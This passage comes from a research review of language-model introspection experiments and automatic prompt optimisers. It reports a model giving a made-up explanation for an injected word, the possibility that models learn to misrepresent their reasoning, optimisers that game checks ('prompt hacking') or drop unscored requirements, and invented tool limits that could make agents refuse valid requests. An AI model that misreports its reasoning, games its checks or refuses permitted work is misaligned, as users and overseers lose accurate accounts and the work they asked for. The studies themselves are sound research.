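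But a label derived from the activations can still be predictable from the sentence alone. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the fixed numbers that represent each token before the network processes any context. Without access to the measured activations, these classifiers predicted the labels about as well as the model did. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that a sentence's meaning no longer predicted them, the model's accuracy fell to near chance.

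Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a related study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The labels in that study reflected whether a model's activations favoured its own knowledge or a false claim in the prompt, such as that Infiniti cars are made by Fiat. Classifiers that saw only the names involved ("Nissan" and "Fiat") predicted the labels as well as the model did, or better. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels largely depend on how common the names are. The models may have been monitoring themselves, but they could have passed both tests without doing so.

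Concept injection doesn't have this flaw, because the text is identical with and without an injection. But Singh and colleagues object that the model might detect only that something is odd, regardless of the source. To test this, they added trials that left the activations alone and instead used a passage in the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up constantly.

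Given only the choice between an injected thought and nothing, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 11% of the real injections and in 49% of the trials with the altered prompt. It never did so in the control trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. The researchers then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

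| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Altered the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The injections evidently affected Llama, which answered "nothing" far less often when one was present. But it failed to identify whether the cause was in its activations or its prompt. Gemma and Qwen3-32B also failed the three-way test.

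This is a serious problem for the claim that models know someone has tampered with their activations, but less so for the claim that they register something about their internal state. A passage demanding constant talk of apples presumably strengthens the network's "apple" pattern, so a model that can answer only "injected thought" or "nothing" has some reason to choose "injected thought". Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from.

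Llama also missed the altered prompt more than half the time, although the passage was visible. It may have failed partly because it misunderstood the task. Llama best detected injections at layer 2 of 80, where the network has barely begun to process the text. Those injections may have been hard to distinguish from a change of wording. Lindsey's best results came from much deeper in the network. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Claude because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

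Singh and colleagues' argument that a model must represent its internal states, and not merely use them, also applies here, and no result of this kind could answer it. Suppose an injection makes the numbers in the activations unusually large, and a feature that responds to large numbers raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The sentence would be reliable, but the mechanism would be no more introspective than a smoke alarm. For stronger evidence, Singh and colleagues would want the internal signal to respond to many kinds of abnormal processing, to affect other behaviour such as how cautiously the model answers, and not to respond when the numbers are large for a normal reason.

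### Asking where instead of what

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) uses a stricter task to address several of these objections. The model sees a list of ten numbered tokens. The researchers inject a concept into the activations for one of the tokens, or for none, and the model has to give the number of the affected token or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer the answer from its own earlier words, and no grader has to interpret its reply.

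The researchers repeated the task with digits, letters and number words as labels, in normal and shuffled order. On average across these versions, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. A general tendency to say yes can't explain these results, because it wouldn't help a model name the right position. However, false alarms were far more common than in Lindsey's tests. With shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

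Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. They replaced the outputs of selected heads with the same heads' outputs from a different run and observed how the answer changed. 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers, 3–4% of the total, strongly influenced whether the model reported a position at all. One or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the gate heads received outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads received outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model named the position from the router heads' run in about 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3–5%.

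Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs made the model answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the location. Zou and colleagues argue from this that the network first determines whether to report anything, so it doesn't translate the injection directly into an answer. They take this as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion. They also reject Singh and colleagues' contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. On Lindsey's criteria, detecting an anomaly in one's own activations is introspective if the report depends on the anomaly internally and is not a direct translation of it.

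Both sides accept that models can detect some injected changes, so this part of the dispute is mostly about the word "introspection". The more useful disagreement is over which changes they detect. When Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same size as the concepts, the models reported a position no more often than they did with no injection. This is evidence that the models don't respond to just any large disturbance. But the comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers searched each model's English vocabulary for the 300 it located best and did no such selection for the random patterns. Lindsey did get Opus 4.1 to report random patterns in 9 of 100 trials by making them larger.

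They also replaced one of the ten tokens with the concept word, without an injection. The models named its position in only about 1–11% of trials, so they were not simply picking out a word by its meaning. But this doesn't settle whether a model would mistake odd text for an injection. The ten tokens are already miscellaneous, so replacing one doesn't make the list look strange. The task includes no trial with text as blatantly strange as Singh and colleagues' altered prompts.

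The injections were also three to six times the size of the activations they changed, and the researchers made them in the first few layers. Because the task is only to locate the change, a model could succeed without knowing anything about what was injected.

### Changing a state from a score alone

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. Models told to think about aquariums while copying out a sentence had activations closer to the aquarium pattern than models told not to, though both were above the usual level. But both instructions contain the word "aquariums", and reading it would activate the pattern anyway.

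Aoki and colleagues designed their neurofeedback test to remove such clues. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and to make its score as high as possible. After each repetition, they gave it a score from 0 to 100. The score came from a classifier that used the model's activations to estimate, for example, how positive the sentence was. Nothing in the conversation revealed where the score came from. For comparison, the researchers reversed the scores in some sessions and used random numbers in others.

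After 50 rounds, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction, but all the effects were smaller than half a standard deviation. More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment data. Qwen3-8B produced 19 of them, while the larger Qwen3-32B produced only six. In the main sentiment test, the activations became more positive over time even when the scores were random, so an upward trend alone would have been misleading.

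This design addresses Singh and colleagues' objection to the biofeedback study, because an outsider who reads the conversation can't tell what the score measures. Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models could control their activations, but Aoki and colleagues point out that those models could have succeeded by writing an obviously kind sentence. Little of the effect remains when models can't succeed that way.

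The result is only weak evidence against Lindsey's or Zou and colleagues' findings, because the models had to change a state rather than report one, and had to work out which state to change from a series of scores. A model could fail at that and still answer a direct question about its activations. Aoki and colleagues say that failure on their task doesn't rule out the ability.

### "Why did you answer that?"

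Users rarely ask about injected thoughts. Suppose a model leaves column F out of a sales total and, when the user asks why, replies that the column looked like a duplicate of column E. Nobody planted the cause of the omission, so the user has no record of it to check the reply against. The model could have come up with a plausible reason by rereading the workbook and its own answer.

When Opus 4.1 accepted the prefilled word "bread" as its own, it explained that it had been thinking of a short story in which bread came up after a line about the crooked painting. Anthropic knew that the real cause was the injection and describes the explanation as made up. The model's claim to have meant the word did depend on its internal state, but the reason it gave did not, and a reader of the reply could not have told the difference. People also often explain their behaviour by causes that had nothing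 to do with it, as Nisbett and Wilson showed in a classic 1977 review that Singh and colleagues cite.

The "apple" results suggest that the specific parts of a self-report are the least reliable. Qwen could correctly report that something had happened and still fluently name the wrong thing. A user who asks "Why did you answer that?" is requesting this kind of specific content and assuming that the model has an explanation to give. In the injection tests, by contrast, models could report noticing nothing, and the near absence of false alarms depended on their doing so. Lindsey also mentions earlier work in which models inaccurately described how they do arithmetic, which is closer to what a user would be asking about.

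A model's report of doubt, such as "something seems off with column F", may therefore deserve more trust than its explanation of the problem, though none of these experiments tested reports of ordinary mistakes. The absence of a warning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because Opus 4.1 missed most injections even when Lindsey had told it what to look for.

Anthropic suggests that more reliable introspection might one day let developers debug a model by asking it to explain itself, but says that developers would need to validate the explanations, partly because a model might learn to misrepresent its thinking. A user can already do some of this validation with the workbook. If the model's explanation is that it skipped column F because it looked like a duplicate, the user can change the column so that it clearly isn't a duplicate and run the task again several times. If the model still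 leaves the column out, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it now includes the column, the explanation gains some support, though this support comes from the model's behaviour rather than its insight into itself.

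## How does a model rewrite a prompt?

Most methods for rewriting prompts work by experiment. They change the prompt, run the task again, and keep the change if the results improve. They differ mainly in how much evidence they give the model that rewrites the prompt before it proposes a change.

### One rewrite from the prompt alone

General advice about good instructions can be enough to improve a prompt, even when the writer model has seen no attempts at the task.

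In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested rewrites of tool descriptions, the short texts that tell an agent what a tool does and what inputs it takes. One set of rewrites followed general guidelines, such as stating when to use the tool and which values it accepts. With these rewrites, an agent built on GPT-4.1 completed 41.5% of the requests that needed several tools, up from 33.5% with the original descriptions. But descriptions from EasyTool, an earlier rewriting method, did worse than the originals on the same benchmark. Guo and colleagues think EasyTool's developers had tuned it for older models.

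It is hard to tell whether a rewrite will help just by reading it. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared similar prompts on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using Google's PaLM 2-L. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. A writer that hadn't seen the scores would have had no reason to expect the combined version to do worst. PaLM 2-L is an old model and had no assistant training, so newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

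### Many candidates and a score

The early methods dealt with this by generating many prompts and testing them. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which gives a writer model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks for an instruction that would produce those outputs from the inputs. The writer model proposes many candidates. To save computation, APE first runs the task model with each candidate on a few examples and scores the results, then tests only the promising candidates on more examples.

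Zhou and colleagues tested APE on 24 simple language tasks. On every task, it beat an earlier method that used a model-written instruction without any search. The researchers also had the model write variations on the best candidate instructions over several rounds, which raised the average score but hardly changed the top score.

In each round of OPRO, Yang and colleagues' method, the model that writes the prompts is given the 20 best prompts so far, listed from lowest to highest score with their scores, and three example problems. It then writes eight new prompts. In one run, the starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem", scored 60.5%. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% in the fourth round, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% in the sixth. A hundred rounds later, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scored 80.2%.

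In another run, PaLM 2-L was both the writer and the task model. Since it had no assistant training, Yang and colleagues had it write prompts by continuing a list of phrases and scores. It started from an empty prompt and "The answer is", which scored about 33%, and by the 13th round it had found "Let's do it:", which scored 75.1%. The model improved its own prompt just by continuing the pattern in the list, without answering any questions about itself.

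### Reading the failures

If a prompt scores 60%, the score alone doesn't explain the other 40%. Later methods therefore let the writer read traces of failed attempts.

*TextGrad* (2024) adapts the standard method for training neural networks, which works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how each weight should change. TextGrad uses written criticism instead of numbers. Suppose a model extracts sales figures from a workbook using one prompt, then summarises them using another. A critic model first comments on the summary. It uses that comment to work out what was wrong with the extracted figures, and then what to change in the prompt that produced them.

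Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written diagnosis with a search over many prompts. In outline, their prompt optimiser works as follows:

1. Divide the examples into a training set, which the writer model may read, and a validation set, which it may not. Score the starting prompt on every validation example and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the task model under it on three training examples. Record the traces and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of missed requirements.
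3. Give all of this to the writer model, which diagnoses what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same three examples, and discard it if the score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget of attempts runs out. Then return the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

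In step 2, GEPA can pick a prompt that doesn't have the highest average score. Suppose prompt A gets the first three of four validation workbooks right, and prompt B gets only the fourth right. GEPA keeps both as possible starting points because B may contain a useful instruction that A lacks. It picks A three times as often because A is best on three workbooks and B on one. GEPA would drop a prompt that got only the first workbook right, since A does at least as well on every workbook and better on two.

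Agrawal and colleagues tested this selection rule with the small open model Qwen3 8B on four tasks. The rule raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when they always revised the prompt with the highest average. With GPT-4.1 Mini on six tasks, GEPA raised the average test score from 53.0 to 65.2, and TextGrad raised it to 59.1. The GEPA runs with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total. GEPA uses most of its attempts to score candidates on the validation set, not to produce traces for the writer to read.

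### One prompt through two rounds

One of the six tasks involves two models. A trusted model receives a user's private request and rewrites it so that an untrusted outside model can help without learning who the user is. The score combines the quality of the final response with how little private information leaks. Agrawal and colleagues print several successive versions of the trusted model's prompt:

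| Version | Score | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 82.3 | A request that protects the user's privacy, with no advice on how to write one |
| After one revision | 91.0 | General terms in place of names, dates, places and links, while keeping the purpose of the request; a paragraph explaining the choices |
| After two revisions | 94.4 | The same, plus summaries in place of essays and other texts the user supplied, and a note that invented characters are fictional |

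The starting prompt is two sentences long. The first revision is about a page of headings and rules, many of which a careful person could have written without seeing any traces. The second revision contains more details that seem to come from particular attempts. For example, it includes an instruction to write "an interdisciplinary health minor" instead of a university's course code, "HHV".

Each revision changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the scores which of the new rules helped. The next version was even longer but scored only 94.7.

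Neither revision required introspection. Anyone who saw the course code in a trace could have added a rule against it, and the score determines whether the rule stays.

Agrawal and colleagues also optimised a set of prompts using only Qwen3 8B, then gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on which model had produced the traces. The remaining 3.2 points might reflect weaknesses peculiar to GPT-4.1 Mini, or GPT-4.1 Mini may write better prompts than Qwen3 8B.

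### Rewriting without scores or traces

A score usually requires correct answers to compare with, and many users have none. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) replaces the score with a preference between two outputs. The method takes two prompts from a pool and runs the task model with each. A judge model compares the outputs against criteria written in ordinary language, picks the better one and explains what was wrong with the other. A writer model uses this feedback to revise the losing prompt, and the method adds the new version to the pool. The judge never sees the prompts, so their wording can affect its choice only through the outputs.

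Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on nine reasoning tasks, with GPT-4o doing the tasks and GPT-5 as the judge and prompt writer. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 71.3% with a basic prompt, 83.9% after PrefPO without access to correct answers, and 87.5% after PrefPO with access to them. Part of the gain may come from the starting pool of prompts, which already included one telling the model to think step by step. Where a validation set existed, the researchers chose the final prompt by its score on that set, so the judge's preferences alone may not account for the results.

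The judge also has to be able to recognise a good answer. On a task that asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, accuracy was 67.7% without access to the correct answers and 81.8% with it, and giving the judge more unlabelled examples didn't help. Singhal and colleagues think the judge could not reliably tell which of two answers was right. Preferences probably work better for requirements that are visible in the output, such as a word limit.

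Guo and colleagues' main method, Trace-Free+, uses traces only while training the model that writes tool descriptions. It is meant for tools that are new or too sensitive to try out. The researchers collected traces of agents using 991 tools and used them to help produce improved descriptions. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write these descriptions. Early in training, it usually saw a summary of the traces alongside the original description. Later, it mostly had to produce the same improved description without the summary. They wanted it to learn what kinds of detail traces tend to reveal, so that it could supply such details for a tool nobody had used yet.

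One tool finds the year in which a scientific work appeared. Its original description does not say what form the title should take, so an agent asked about Newton's law of gravitation enters "Law of Universal Gravitation", which fails. If the description specifies the full title, the agent enters *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and gets the answer. A model that rewrites descriptions and has seen many such failures can learn to specify the form of an input before an agent gets it wrong.

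Guo and colleagues tested the trained writer on tools it had not seen in training. With the writer's descriptions, the GPT-4.1 agent completed 44.6% of the requests that needed several tools, about three percentage points more than with descriptions based on general guidelines. On requests that needed only one tool, it did about a point worse. The advantage was much larger on a separate set of requests to a film database, where the agent completed 74.9% with the trained writer's descriptions, 58.0% with the guideline versions and 49.5% with the originals.

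However, the writer has no trace to correct its wrong guesses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may invent limits the tool doesn't have, but they did not measure how often this happens. An agent following such a limit might refuse a valid request.

### Why the winning score is too high

Any method that tests several prompts and keeps the best will tend to overstate how good the winner is. Suppose a writer produces ten prompts, and the task model's true accuracy is 70% under every one of them. A program scores each prompt on its own set of 50 independent examples. Chance alone will make the scores differ, with a standard error of

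√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores lies on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the expected score of the winner is roughly

70% + 1.54 × 6.5 ≈ 80%.

The program would report a ten-point improvement even though no prompt was better than any other. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the error, so the top-scoring prompt would appear to score about 75% with 200 examples per prompt and 72.5% with 800. Testing more prompts inflates the top score further. Optimisers usually score all the prompts on the same examples. The scores then tend to rise and fall together, which makes the prompts easier to compare, but the top score is still too high on average.

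The remedy is to score the winning prompt on held-out examples, which played no part in writing or choosing it. In this case, its average score on the new examples would be 70%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this test is necessary even though the model's weights never change. The researcher has still used the original examples to choose the prompt, which is also true when a person tries ten prompts by hand.

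*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much scores overstated accuracy when Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions. A program kept the best version if it scored higher than the current instruction. When the program scored instructions on the same 16 examples in every round, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on held-out examples. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

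The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the existing instruction, depending on the model and task, and using a stronger model to write them helped little. Most later rewrites were therefore harmful, and a program with few examples had trouble identifying the exceptions. Hu and Tang found that GEPA's validation scores were also overstated, by up to 26 points with 16 validation examples. Agrawal and colleagues mostly used far more validation examples, up to 300, and their reported test scores come from separate examples.

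Sometimes the improvement disappears on new examples. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a skill document, on two recent open models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, SkillOpt raised one model's score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the examples used for selection, but the score on held-out questions fell by 3.2 points. On a set of maths problems, however, GEPA raised held-out accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% for one model and from 85.2% to 90.8% for the other.

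How easily an optimiser can find a better prompt depends on how much the prompts really differ. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, divide the variation in prompts' scores into two parts:

expected variance of scores = variance from random differences between responses + variance of the prompts' true accuracies

In the example of the ten equal prompts, the second part is zero, so there is no better prompt to find. Gao and colleagues found that this part was large on a test of following precise instructions and small on AIME, a mathematics competition. With the small Qwen model they used, GEPA improved results on the instruction-following test but not on AIME.

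More examples reduce the random part, but they can also make the prompts look more alike, because a prompt that helps with one AIME problem may hurt on another, and averaging over many problems hides both effects. Gao and colleagues therefore selected the two problems, out of 30, on which the choice of prompt mattered most, and used only those two to train a model to write prompts. The resulting prompt also improved results on other sets of reasoning problems, which is much stronger evidence than a high score on two problems.

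### What goes wrong in rewritten prompts

Rewritten prompts tend to grow, because a model shown a failure usually adds a rule and seldom has a reason to delete one. Singhal and colleagues compared the optimisers TextGrad and PrefPO on 148 prompts, each containing requirements that a program could check, such as a minimum number of sentences. TextGrad's prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long. Longer prompts cost more to run and are harder to maintain. Repetition is also common. In prompts from MIPROv2, an optimiser that adds worked examples to the instructions, about a third of the text was repetitive.

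A rewrite can also change what the user asked for. In one case, TextGrad turned "at least 50" sentences into "exactly 65". A response with 65 sentences passes the check with a safe margin, but the user never asked for that number. Other rewrites banned words that the original had allowed. Singhal and colleagues call this "prompt hacking". A judge model flagged it in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the difference between the methods is more reliable than either figure.

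Requirements can disappear for a similar reason. If the score depends only on whether the sales totals are right, a rewrite that drops "do not change the original file" loses no points. A loop like GEPA's has no mechanism for keeping a requirement that neither the score nor the feedback covers.

Details from the examples can also end up in the prompt. GEPA's instructions to the writer call for "niche and domain specific" facts, since the task model may not have them later. This makes sense when the facts apply to future cases. But a later version of the privacy prompt contains what looks like a real person's full name, copied from an example to illustrate what the model should remove, so anyone who shared the prompt would also reveal the name.

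Even harmless-looking additions to a prompt can lower a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for irrelevant additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME without contradicting the task. It found a prompt that mentioned, among other things, that honey never spoils. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of its answer. An ordinary optimiser would reject a prompt that lowered accuracy this much on its validation examples, but it could miss one that did so only on kinds of input those examples don't include.

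Asking the writer to change as little as possible reduces some of these faults. In a version of PrefPO with this instruction, prompts were 2.2 times their original length, and the judge flagged 31% for hacking. But the share of prompts that passed every check in all 20 trial runs fell from 82.4% to 75.7%.

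## Do model-written prompts beat human-written ones?

Prompt optimisers usually beat the prompt they start from, but that prompt is often a sentence or two that nobody worked hard on. *GFlowPO* (2026), for example, introduces an optimiser that does much better than "manual prompts", which its appendix describes as concise, fixed task descriptions. *DelvePO* (2025) also reports large gains over human-written prompts, though some of its datasets had no expert-written prompt to compare with. These results show that a model can add useful detail to a bare instruction, but a specialist could presumably do that too.

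Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues made a stronger claim in the title of their 2022 paper, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. But their tasks were simple enough to specify in a short instruction, so expertise in writing prompts could make little difference.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an analyst spends ten minutes writing a prompt for totalling regional sales, while an optimiser tests hundreds of prompts on 300 workbooks with known correct totals. If the optimiser's prompt wins, it may have won because the optimiser had the workbooks to test against, rather than because the optimiser is better at writing prompts. A fair test would give the analyst the same workbooks and scores, and enough time to use them. It would then compare both prompts on workbooks that neither side had seen.

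The effort behind human-written and model-written prompts is hard to compare, because people spend working hours and an optimiser spends computation. Giving both the same amount of money would be reasonable. The optimiser would then have a real advantage, since Agrawal and colleagues' GEPA runs on six tasks cost $86 in total, which would buy very little of a specialist's time.

The held-out test also has to be large enough to show a difference between the prompts. If two prompts each get about 70% of 100 workbooks right and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Testing both on the same workbooks usually reduces this, but a two-point lead would still be weak evidence that one prompt is better.

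None of the studies below meets all of these conditions, though several come much closer than a comparison with a bare prompt.

### Experts against an optimiser on three language tasks

The most careful comparison is *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, 2026), from the translation company Smartling. It compares three kinds of prompt. Experts wrote the first by hand. The second was a minimal prompt produced with DSPy, a programming framework that generates prompts from a developer's declaration of a task's inputs and outputs. The third was the minimal prompt after optimisation with GEPA, which revises a prompt based on failed attempts.

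They tested all three on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a compressed version of Qwen3 8B. In each case, a larger model from the same developer wrote the revisions. Professional linguists prepared the correct answers, and each test set had about 1,000 examples.

In the first task, the model had to correct a translation so that it used the terms in a customer's glossary. The expert and optimised prompts produced translations of similar quality, with no significant differences. The optimised prompts led the models to use more of the required terms, but the difference was large only when the researchers split the job into three stages. In that setup, GPT-4.1-mini used 91% of the terms with the optimised prompts and 77% with the experts' prompts. The figures were 91% and 82% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 82% and 74% for Qwen. When a single prompt covered the whole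 job, the two rates were within three percentage points of each other for every model.

These small differences come from a comparison that slightly favoured the optimiser, GEPA. The researchers ran GEPA with three scoring rules on this task and reported the best test-set result for each measure, while the experts had only one entry. The scoring rule made almost no difference for three of the five models, so this advantage was probably small.

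The second task was translation from English into ten languages. The table gives the average BLEU score, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the wording matches a human translation.

| Model | Expert prompt | Minimal prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.9 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
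| Qwen3 8B | 46.1 | 48.0 | 47.3 |

The expert and optimised prompts differed significantly only on Gemini, where the expert prompt scored higher. On Qwen, the minimal prompt scored significantly higher than the expert prompt and slightly higher than the optimised one. Changing the model affected scores far more than changing who wrote the prompt, at least when one of the models was Qwen.

In the third task, the model had to decide whether a translation contained an error and, if so, give its type and severity. The results below are F1 scores for a single prompt that covers the whole task. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

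| Model | Finding errors: expert | Minimal | Optimised | Naming the type: expert | Minimal | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

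Every model was best at finding errors with the experts' prompts, three of them significantly so. Four models were better at naming the type of error with the optimised prompts, two of them significantly so. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen were worse at finding errors with the optimised prompt than with the minimal one.

The score that GEPA was trying to raise may explain this. It gave 1 point for correctly passing a clean translation and 0 for a wrong verdict. Catching an error earned 0.5 points, plus up to 0.5 more for the right type and severity. Suppose a model thinks that a translation contains an error with probability p, and that it would earn 0.75 points for catching one. Flagging the translation has an expected score of 0.75p and passing it has an expected score of 1 − p, so flagging pays only when

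p > 1 / 1.75 ≈ 57%.

A prompt that lets doubtful translations pass can therefore score well while missing errors.

A variant of the experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers split the job into two stages, GEPA optimised the error-finding prompt for plain accuracy. Four of the five models then found errors significantly better with GEPA's prompts than with the experts' two-stage prompts, though the experts' single prompt still had the highest error-finding score on every model. The glossary task fits this explanation less well, because optimising for BLEU did not consistently produce the best BLEU scores.

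GEPA also had far more labelled data than the experts. It could use 60% of each dataset, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 labelled examples per task. The experts relied mainly on their knowledge of translation, repeated testing and some examples where these were available. For the error-checking task, GEPA also produced a separate prompt for each language, while the experts wrote one for all six. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance in data but do not report how long the experts spent.

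The researchers also limited the optimiser by running GEPA in the mode that uses the least compute and always starting it from the minimal prompt rather than the experts' version. The experts were limited too, since their prompts contained no worked examples and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Nobody assessed the translations by reading them, so it is unclear whether a customer would notice a two-point difference in BLEU.

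The experts matched a search over 1,500 labelled examples with little or no labelled data, which is impressive and suggests that they would have won more often with equal access to labelled data. A company that already has the examples may reasonably not care, because it can get about the same quality without the experts.

### Anthropic's rewritten tools

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports a clearer win for its model, Claude. To improve the tools that let Claude use Slack and the project-management service Asana, Anthropic's engineers wrote realistic tasks with answers they could check, ran agents on them, and pasted the transcripts into Claude Code. Claude then rewrote the tools. On held-out tasks, agents did better with Claude's versions than with the human-written ones.

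According to the article, this process also improved on "expert" versions that Claude had written. So the gain seems to have come from testing and revising rather than from a model being the author. An engineer who read the same transcripts might have made many of the same changes.

The article does not report how many test tasks there were, how many times the team ran each one, how long the researchers had worked on their own versions, or whether they had already revised those versions using transcripts. Claude could change a tool's code and the data it returned as well as its description, so the comparison covers more than prompt writing.

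Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent that tests tools. When given a tool with a flawed description, the agent tried the tool dozens of times, found where it went wrong and rewrote the description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time because they avoided most of the mistakes.

This is good evidence that a model can repair instructions after trying them out. It is little evidence that a model does this better than a person, because the comparison was with a description already known to be bad, and Anthropic mentions no human rewrite of the same tool. Anthropic also doesn't say how many tools or tasks the 40% figure is based on, or whether accuracy changed along with speed.

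Anthropic also warns against relying too heavily on what agents say about their difficulties. It recommends reading the raw transcripts, because what an agent leaves out of its feedback can matter more than what it includes. For example, Claude kept adding "2025" to its web search queries, which made the results worse. The team found this in the record of its searches and fixed it by changing the tool's description.

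### Prompts that somebody had already refined

*APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts from an optimiser based on GEPA with prompts that Takada and another researcher had refined by hand in an earlier study. The task was to work out which messages in a busy chat channel belong to the same conversation when several run at once. Qwen3.5-9B sorted the messages, and a different Qwen model wrote the optimiser's revisions.

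On a test set of 5,000 messages that the optimiser had not used, the best optimised prompt averaged 68.7 across seven measures, compared with 57.5 for the best manual prompt. The same optimised prompt also beat the best manual prompts on two other collections of chats without further optimisation.

Most of that improvement came from changing how the prompt laid out the chat. For example, the optimiser added lists of participants and marked later messages as context that the model could not select. Rewriting only the task instructions sometimes produced no improvement. Takada's earlier work had shown that layout matters, so the choice to search there came from a human.

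The optimiser had several advantages in this comparison. It could make 100,000 model calls per run, and the manual prompt does not appear to have been refined for this Qwen model. The researchers also picked each side's best setting by its test score, and they had more optimised settings to choose from than manual ones. An 11-point gap is probably too large to be explained by that choice, but they ran each optimisation only once.

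The improvement also depended on the model. When Takada and colleagues gave the optimised layouts to Google's Gemma 4 12B, most did worse than the simple starting prompt. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) also found that gains from optimisation often failed to carry over to another benchmark or model. Human-written prompts can fail to transfer too.

Some of an optimiser's apparent skill can come from copying answers out of its examples. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) guarded against this in *HALLMARK* when they optimised a prompt for detecting fabricated or incorrect references in scientific papers. They told the model revising the prompt to describe failures only in general terms, and banned it from copying author names, titles, citation keys or statistics about the dataset.

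Their starting point was the prompt they had written for the whole benchmark, and they optimised it for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of bad references caught + share of good references passed) / 2

Balanced accuracy rose from 70.0% to 80.0% on the 200 examples used to choose the prompt, but only from 70.2% to 76.1% on 831 held-out references. The gain was about four points smaller on the held-out references, even with the guard in place.

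| Model and prompt | Bad references caught | Good references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, original prompt | 87.1% | 46.8% |
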